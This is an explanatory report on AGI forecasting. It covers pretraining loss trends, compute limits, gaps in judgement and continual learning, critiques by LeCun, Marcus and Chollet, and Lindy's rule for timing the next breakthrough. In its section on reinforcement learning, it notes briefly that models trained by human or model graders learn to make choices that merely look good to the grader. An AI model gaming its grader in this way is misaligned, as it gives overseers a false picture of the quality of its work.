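Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that central estimates for AGI from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. They recommend that independent institutions stress-test these models as thoroughly as climate models are tested. They think that compute trends have a sound basis in chip economics and investment, but that outsiders have done little to check the step from compute to AGI.

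### Why prediction error has no point marked AGI

Prediction error, or pretraining loss, is a more direct indicator of what a model can do than compute is, because it measures the result of training. Developers often call it log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3 and 90% gives 0.1. Log-perplexity is the average loss over every token in a large text.

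Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this number is the best guide to the course of progress in AI. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and Pachocki regards most other techniques in the field as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

AI passed human-level prediction loss years ago, so that loss can't serve as the end point for AGI. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token of web text than even a small version of GPT-3. The lowest possible loss, E, isn't the right end point either, because a model that reached it would estimate the odds of every next word as accurately as possible, which is far beyond any human writer.

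Averaging also hides which tokens a model has learned to predict better, so a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability or hardly any. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument. A model that raises its probability for that token from 1% to 50% lowers its average loss by only 0.004. It would get about the same reduction by raising its probability for all the easy tokens from 90% to 90.4%.

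### The fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models (models before any later training), going back to GPT-3.5, to give developers a shared measure on which they could agree limits. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes the results as a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and 47% with the mathematics model, and would be about 50% at OpenAI's next milestone.

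Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR by fitting two straight lines to 13 models, and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

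Scaling laws imply that if effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the avoidable error shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. An acceleration requires either much faster growth in effective compute or a change in what the numbers measure.

The break may look larger than it was if earlier progress was understated. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. In between, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96,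 enough to hide most of the progress expected over three years at the slow rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its set of unseen code is small. The blog post still concludes that the acceleration is probably real.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that Brockman described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then trained on computing power it already had. gw says other explanations must improve on this one, but doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

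The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the rate since February, and nearly three years at the earlier rate. If the recent fall came from a backlog, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than either. From GPT-4 to the mathematics model, loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

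Data from a second company weakens the case for a break across the whole industry. Anthropic published its curve in December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different texts, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

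### Why ability didn't jump with it

If loss tracked ability closely, other measures should also have risen above their earlier trends in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no such rise in Epoch AI's capability index or in its own. METR researchers offered a tentative explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning through a problem before answering. Improving that skill raises test scores without changing the base model's loss, and OpenAI's models have combined lower loss and better use of tokens in different proportions over time.

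Reasoning models are the clearest case of capability rising while pretraining loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. The same thing happened shortly before the break, when OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro four months later, while loss barely changed.

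Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, draws the same conclusion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He isn't a sceptic about loss in general, since he led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI.

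*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that about half of the recent progress in open models is not reflected in lower loss. The estimate covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, and predicted its score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models as a group improved.

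The same loss therefore corresponds to more ability as training methods improve. If a loss of 0.70 were enough for AGI with the training methods of 2028, it might not have been enough with those of 2026. Ivanov's result may not apply to the leading closed models, which have had much more reinforcement learning. It does resolve one worry about OpenAI's data, that recent models look better because developers train them on more code. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead.

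### How long compute can keep growing

The largest training runs can't keep growing fourfold a year indefinitely. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Supply of chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing signals between and within chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

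Power is the tightest constraint. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 50 times as large as the biggest run at the end of 2026, if the extrapolation to 4 × 10²⁷ is right. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, developers would reach that size in the autumn of 2029. Better methods would multiply effective compute by about another 20 in that time, for a total increase of roughly 1,000 times. Genewein and colleagues expect the same growth in effective compute by the end of the decade if nothing major gets in the way, though they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. A thousandfold increase would take AI past Davidson's threshold for 20% of cognitive tasks, but his threshold for all of them would still be more than 1,000 times higher, and Cotra's figure for evolution more than 10 million times higher.

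Money could run out before power does. Spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $39 billion in four years, $240 billion in six and about $9.5 trillion in ten, which is more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. If spending levelled off while chips and methods kept improving as before, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of elevenfold, and each tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of a year. Methods might also improve more slowly, because researchers need growing amounts of compute to test them.

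The shortage of text is less certain to matter. The Chinchilla results imply about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's central estimate is that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. Developers can reuse text, add images and video, or have models produce their own data by attempting problems and acting in simulations, which Genewein and colleagues think may solve the problem fairly smoothly. The last method is largely reinforcement learning, and the more compute developers move to it, the less of AI's progress will appear in pretraining loss.

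## What is still missing, and can Transformer-based systems supply it?

In parts of mathematics, AI now does better than the experts. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check, but that a brute-force search would probably never have found it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, as did OpenAI's proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25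 operations, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. OpenAI also reports new results on old open problems in fields including cryptography and complexity theory.

### Where people still do better

AI does worse on work that is harder to check than a proof, which a computer or a patient expert can verify. METR's November 2026 update included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had used a similar test in September, when it had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. One of the five tasks it set was based on a collection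 of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently a design can be competent without being one METR would use. These tasks have no answer key, so the score is the opinion of a few specialists, and part of the gap could be a difference in taste. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

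The weakness also appears in longer projects. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

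OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the same unevenness on the company's own work. The figures, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes, are estimates of how often agents finish a research task without human help:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
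| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | | 25% |

The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. The odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.6 from the shorter band to the longer one, and by a factor of 11 from monitoring to writing serving code. At the first rate, length would have to double five times to lower the odds as much as that change in task does. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of work probably also differ in length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, and that OpenAI still calls humans "central to AI development".

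In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and set prices, while people stocked the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and gave discounts when customers talked it into them. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop lost money. A second trial, with newer models and stricter procedures, had mostly stopped losing money by December 2025. But the AI manager was still ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

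Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, which makes it easier to compare models. Each model starts with $500 and has a year to trade. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, then the best result, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Wiblin (2026) describes more recent trials in a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers such experiments the best available measure of the gap between AI performance on tidy and messy work, and calls the nature of that gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

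If the gap is a matter of degree, it should shrink as models improve, as the gaps in mathematics did. Several well-known researchers instead think that Transformers trained mainly on text lack something that more training of the same sort won't supply, though they disagree about what it is.

### How much a Transformer can work out in one pass

One objection is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. Suppose someone shuffles five numbered cups by swapping two at a time, a thousand times, and asks where each cup ended up. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one by one, but a network with 100 layers runs out of steps long before the end. It could instead combine swaps in parallel, but William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a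 Transformer of fixed depth can't solve such problems once the list of swaps is long enough.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a 100-layer network that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to a million layers one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the problem's length, a Transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

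Models can also do more in a single pass than they used to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test on 37 sets of questions that Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). Its 50% time horizon without written reasoning was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Before Astra, the researchers' median forecast was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra also followed chains of ten lookups, each depending on the last, without a mistake.

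The estimate is loose. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few hard questions to fit a curve. The raw fit gave two and a half hours, and the researchers reduced it to about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of very long tasks on which they assumed Astra would score zero. Astra also solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a similar game with arithmetic, so many short problems still don't fit into one pass. When the researchers added 500 counting numbers to the prompt, the score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they may have given the network more positions at which to calculate.

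### Imitation and reward

A second objection is that a system that learns by predicting what people wrote can only imitate them. This describes the base models of 2020 fairly well, but reasoning models also learn from whether their own attempts succeed. A program trained by reward can discover things its makers didn't know. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

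It is less clear how far reinforcement learning has taken language models beyond imitation. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that reasoning models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to use methods they already had. However, the experiments used training runs that were small by today's standards, and more reliable use of a method already in the training text does not easily explain the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture. But a new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps in an order that nobody had tried.

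Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and the use of more computing power when answering all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't show which of them caused the change.

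Reinforcement learning helps explain why AI is so much better at proofs than at judgement. A proof checker can grade thousands of attempts in an hour. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, a laboratory running a thousand projects at once would get only a thousand grades in that time, each affected by luck. Newsroom America makes the same point about goals that are poorly defined or slow to confirm. Developers can have people or other models grade the choices immediately, but then the model learns to make choices that look good to the grader. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks, was not surprised that models did badly on them.

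The judgement gap could still close without direct training if skills learned on checkable problems carry over. Opus 5.5's improved test designs may be a sign of that, though Anthropic could also have trained it on similar work.

### Learning on the job

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do. Most current AI systems can't do this. The training that sets a language model's weights ends before its public release, so anything a user explains in one conversation is lost by the next unless the surrounding software saved a note.

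Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't learn to keep learning by imitating people who can. AlphaZero, for example, began with random moves and became stronger than any human player through 700,000 rounds of small changes to its weights. Suppose we train a Transformer to predict AlphaZero's moves, freeze its weights, show it the games from the first thousand rounds and ask for the moves AlphaZero would make after the last. The Transformer would have to work out the effect of the other 699,000 rounds inside its own calculations. The only practical way to find out what those rounds produce is to run them, but then AlphaZero's learning program is doing the learning instead of the Transformer.

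Byrnes thinks the same applies to a person who masters a new field over several years and comes to understand concepts they couldn't have expressed at the start. A frozen model can combine the concepts in its weights in new ways and take in new information from the prompt, but on this view it can't build layer upon layer of concepts that its training never prepared it for. Byrnes told a critic that a larger context wouldn't help, because the right hypothesis lies far outside the set the model can consider.

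Many developers answer that a frozen model with a long prompt and good notes can learn enough. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Without any change to its weights, Gemini then translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. OpenAI's models also did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once the software kept their earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

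A few hundred pages is much less than people learn at work, though. If an employee reads and hears 5,000 words an hour, a working year comes to 10 million words, about 13 times what fits in a million-token prompt. Notes can condense this, but they preserve some kinds of learning better than others. If a company replaced an employee every morning with an equally able stranger who read the predecessor's notes, the stranger would know the clients' names and last week's decisions. It would be much harder for them to sense which clients mean what they say, because the predecessor may not have been able to put that into words.

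The other reply to Byrnes is to let the weights change. At the end of each day or week, a developer could train a model on its experiences from that period, and some of Byrnes's critics expect that a fairly small extension of existing methods will be enough. Byrnes regards this as a different proposal because, if it worked, the learning would come from the program that selects the data and updates the weights, not from imitation. He doubts that anyone can turn today's methods of further training into true continual learning, but his argument doesn't try to prove that it's impossible.

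A Transformer whose weights change every night is still a Transformer, so where the learning comes from doesn't affect whether Transformer-based systems can supply what is missing. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, a December 2025 paper by researchers from Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere, tested something close to this. Its model keeps training as it reads, storing what it has read in its weights instead of looking back over the whole text. With 3 billion parameters, it used long texts as well as a Transformer with full attention did, but it was worse at retrieving an exact detail from far back, a weakness it shares with people.

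Two practical problems remain. A person or program has to decide which of a day's experiences are worth learning from, and those experiences aren't labeled as good or bad examples. Training on new material also tends to damage old skills, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it during ordinary training by mixing new material with old, but doing that every day for every customer is expensive. They also have a commercial reason not to hurry, because if a company releases a better model every few months, a customer's specially trained copy is soon out of date, and the company has to start again or transfer what the copy learned.

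### Data and world models

People also learn from much less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in 2025 to found a company, thinks the comparison should include what children see. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and so has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by sight, roughly the size of the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text is too limited a source, and that people learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching it and acting in it.

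LeCun's alternative, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a system built around a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. The network converts its input into a simplified internal description and predicts how that description will change, which lets it leave out details that can't be predicted. For example, it could predict that a dropped glass will break without predicting the shape of every splinter. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

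LeCun also has an argument against producing text one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, and errors are independent and permanent, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. But reasoning models often detect an error several lines later and go back, and an agent can find errors by running its program. The length of tasks that AI can finish has grown from seconds to a work week since 2019, which couldn't have happened if this calculation applied to these systems.

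The case for world models is stronger. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, was trained on over a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. After this training, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. But V-JEPA 2 is made of Transformers. LeCun objects to training models to predict text, not to the attention mechanism, so if he is right, developers would need a new training method and new data but could keep the 2017 design.

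A common reply to the sceptics' point about efficiency is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. But the human genome's 3 billion or so base pairs hold less than a gigabyte of information, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. That is too little to hold much knowledge of the world but enough to specify a good way of learning, so the reply partly supports the sceptics' view that a much more efficient method exists.

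A better reply is that a developer has to train a model only once. If 100 million people use the model, 15 trillion training tokens come to 150,000 per user, about the length of a long novel. Inefficient learning therefore does little harm where data is plentiful, as it is for programming or school subjects. But it is a serious handicap in a new field of science, or in learning one firm's practices, where there may be no more data than a person would need.

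### Hybrids and novelty

Gary Marcus traces the trouble to the way neural networks generalise. In the 1990s, he trained a small network to repeat binary numbers, so that 0110 gives 0110, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see these examples conclude that the output equals the input. When Marcus gave the network an odd number, it got the last digit wrong, because none of its training examples had a 1 there. It had learned what to output at each position separately instead of learning the general rule. Marcus argues that rules which hold for any input need symbols and variables, as in algebra or ordinary programs, and has long called for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems.

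Researchers at Apple reported a similar failure in June 2025, which Marcus took as support. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time. The models solved small versions but failed completely as the number of discs grew, even when the prompt contained the method. Critics answered that ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, which few people would write out without a mistake, and that a model could easily write a program to solve the puzzle.

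With that answer, developers have moved some way towards Marcus's position without giving up the Transformer. A language model that writes and runs a program, or has a proof checker test every line of its mathematics, is a kind of hybrid. But the symbolic part is a tool the network calls when needed, whereas Marcus wanted symbols built into the way the system thinks.

François Chollet thinks a language model stores a vast number of small programs, each a pattern like "to do this kind of thing, take these steps", and answers by retrieving the closest one. On this view, however many programs it stores, it will fail when a novel situation calls for one it doesn't have. To fix this, he proposes that the system build new programs by searching through combinations of known parts, with a neural network to guide the search.

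When o3 did well on his ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, Chollet called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" in ability. He attributed the result to the kind of search he had recommended, carried out through written reasoning instead of computer code. That explanation is harder to maintain now that GPT-6 Astra, tested without written reasoning, has solved 92% of the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles and 55% of the second, compared with 28% and 1% for GPT-5.5. Astra may have searched for new programs within its layers, or it may have stored many more patterns, because developers can now train on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Stored patterns less easily explain Astra's good results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, because those games come without instructions.

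### Which predictions have held

The sceptics have made predictions definite enough to check:

| Prediction | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no text model, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | 2022 | Failed within about a year |
| Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | 2022 | Failed for ability, partly held for reliability |
| LeCun: errors build up, so long answers are bound to go wrong | 2023 | Failed |
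| Chollet: larger language models won't solve ARC-AGI without a new method | 2024 | Held until reasoning models |
| Marcus: agents will be far from reliable throughout 2025 | 2025 | Held for most of the year |

Wiblin's account of the programmer Andrej Karpathy shows how close the last one was. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession.

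The failed predictions were mostly about things language models would never do. Those that lasted longer were about methods, above all the prediction that training ever larger models on text would not be enough. AI companies now agree in practice, since they add reinforcement learning, tools and notes. One of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's test is to turn arbitrary written proofs into a form a computer can check. Claude Fable 5.2 has done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, but one proof doesn't show that it can do the same for arbitrary proofs. Storing lasting memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero, remains the sceptics' best example of what is still missing.

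Many researchers besides the famous critics share these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. 76% considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. A respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI within ten years could have given the same answer, so the survey doesn't support the common newspaper claim that most researchers think AGI is a long way off.

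The wording leaves open what counts as a current approach. If respondents meant larger models trained on more text, events have largely proved them right. If they meant anything built from Transformers, the question is still open, and they answered before AI began solving famous problems in 2026. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* still said that a growing number of researchers saw the language-model approach as a dead end and were calling for new architectures.

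Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is not a sceptic, but he too has said that researchers have yet to find an architecture that would be as large a gain as the Transformer was. His claim is weaker than the critics' because a better architecture could exist without being necessary for AGI. His remark also concerns efficiency, and a more efficient network with frozen weights would still retain nothing from a conversation after it ended.

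## How long do trends last, and how soon might another breakthrough come?

If AGI needs a method that nobody has found yet, the time remaining depends on when someone finds it. Tests of today's models can't predict that, so forecasters have turned to the history of the field and a rule of thumb about how long things last. Some also use the rule to estimate how long AI will keep improving at its present pace.

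### One more step of the same size

In 2022 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), estimated that deep learning was about one Transformer-sized advance away from human-level AGI. He compared the models of the previous two or three years with those from before the Transformer, and expected that another improvement of that size would produce a system at least as capable as a person.

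To estimate when the next breakthrough might come, Wentworth looked at earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI, which had each lasted 10 to 15 years before a new method took over. The Transformer had come only about five years after the deep learning wave began, and by 2022 another five years had passed, so the next advance seemed due. But one short gap is weak evidence, and he expected the next advance to be harder to find. He gave a 20–30% chance of AGI within about five years, or by about the end of 2027. He would expect AGI to take a good deal longer if a couple of years passed without either such an advance or groups of language models becoming much more capable by working together.

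The five years aren't over. Whether the condition held depends on how one counts reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, just inside the couple of years. By the lowest estimate of the Transformer's value, they were a slightly larger advance than the Transformer. Wentworth didn't count them. Around the end of 2024 he guessed that the excitement about them was overblown. If so, he thought, AGI was still one large advance and about ten years away, and another AI winter (a collapse of interest and funding) was likely within a year or so. If he was wrong, AI might be able to improve itself without help in two or three years.

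No AI winter came, which should make us less confident that the excitement was overblown. For illustration, suppose Wentworth had put a 60% chance on the excitement being overblown, with a 60% chance of a winter if it was and no chance if it wasn't. Without a winter, the chance that it was overblown falls from 60% to about 38%. His next annual post, *The Plan* (2025), gives no new date.

A weakness of the original argument is that it attributes the whole difference between two generations of models to the Transformer, when the later models also had far more compute. A second improvement of that size might therefore not need a new design, and METR's time horizons suggest that it didn't. If we extend the trend back to 2017, horizons doubled between nine and ten times from the first Transformer to GPT-4, and about as many times again from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which is still a Transformer. Yet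 AI isn't at human level in everything, so either a second improvement of that size wasn't enough or METR's tasks make the improvement look larger than it was.

### How new the method has to be

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in his May 2026 essay "New Paradigms Won't Save You" that AGI may not be far away even if sceptics are right that language models can never become AGI. He said the distance depends on how much of the present approach has to be replaced.

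Astral Codex Ten treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. All of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, and their common ancestor with other kinds of neural network is much older. The essay's landmarks after the Transformer are training on human feedback in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. If AGI needs a new method, we can ask where its branch would split from the one that led to chatbots.

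Alexander thinks AGI will very likely still use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. He reads Yann LeCun as wanting to go back only to the point before language models, and Gary Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else. For people who would keep deep learning, AGI needs an advance as large as the Transformer, which was nine years old when Alexander wrote. For people who would replace it, the advance would have to be as large as deep learning itself, which was 16 years old. From these ages alone, he estimated a median wait of nine years for an advance as large as the Transformer, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, he estimated a median wait of 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within five.

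### Lindy's rule

These figures come from Lindy's rule, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long careers and shows would last. The usual derivation is due to the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Suppose something has lasted t years and will last T years in total. If we have come across it at a random moment in its life, the fraction that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which is the same as t/T being greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

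1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

A trend that has lasted nine years (t = 9) has a 9/18, or 50%, chance of ending within the next nine years and a 3/12, or 25%, chance of ending within the next three, as Alexander says. For deep learning, the chance of ending reaches 25% at 5.3 years, which he rounds to five.

The rule gives a finite median wait for the next Transformer, but the mean wait is infinite. The chance of waiting more than s years is 9/(9 + s), which falls so slowly that very long waits dominate the average. If we count every wait of more than 100 years as exactly 100, the mean is 22 years. It rises to about 42 years with a cap of 1,000 years, and to 105 years with a cap of a million.

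People often state the rule in terms of the mean instead of the median. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this changes the forecast. If the mean remaining life always equals the present age t, the chance of lasting another s years is (t/(t + s))². The chance of a new Transformer within three years then rises from 25% to 44%, and the median wait falls to 3.7 years. The mean and the median can't both equal the age, and Alexander's figures use the median.

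### Which event starts the clock

The forecast depends heavily on which advance the next one has to match:

| Advance to match | Year | Median wait from 2026 | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 years | 25% |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 4 years | 43% |
| Written reasoning | 2024 | 2 years | 60% |

Someone who thinks AGI needs one more idea as useful as written reasoning should therefore expect that idea quite soon. But if written reasoning was as large an advance as the Transformer, the last advance of that size came in 2024, and the median wait for another is two years instead of nine. *A bearish take on AI as a treat*, a sceptical forum post, describes reasoning as just an extra layer of computation around the same design, which would mean the last such advance was still the Transformer in 2017.

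Hindsight also affects the list. The Transformer took years to be recognized as a landmark, and the next one may already exist as a paper that few people have noticed. Recent entries may also be smaller advances than older ones, because we remember the minor steps of the past few years and have forgotten those of the 1970s.

If large advances come at regular intervals, as Wentworth's approach assumes, each year without one makes the next more likely to be close. Under Lindy's rule, each such year is instead evidence that large advances are rare, so the expected wait grows. Wentworth used both ideas when he called the next advance slightly late but said that another year or two without it would make him expect a much longer delay.

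In 2022 the two approaches gave similar estimates. Wentworth noted that Transformers took two or three years to look impressive, so a new method would have had to arrive by 2024 or 2025 to produce AGI by 2027. With t = 5, Lindy's rule gives a 29% to 38% chance of a new method arriving by then, a little above his 20–30% for AGI itself.

### When the rule works

When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Ord reports a larger test. In 1993 Gott used the same rule to give 95% ranges for the remaining runs of 44 Broadway plays, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their ranges. But ranges this wide would be hard to get wrong. A 95% range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which puts the wait for the next breakthrough like the Transformer at anywhere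 from 12 weeks to 351 years.

Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that Gott ignores everything we know about the thing whose duration he is predicting. For example, a driver who has gone 100 metres and is 10 metres from a wall shouldn't expect another 100 metres of road. A sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), adds that Gott's reasoning applies to something whose age we don't yet know. Once we learn its age, we should compare it with other things of that age.

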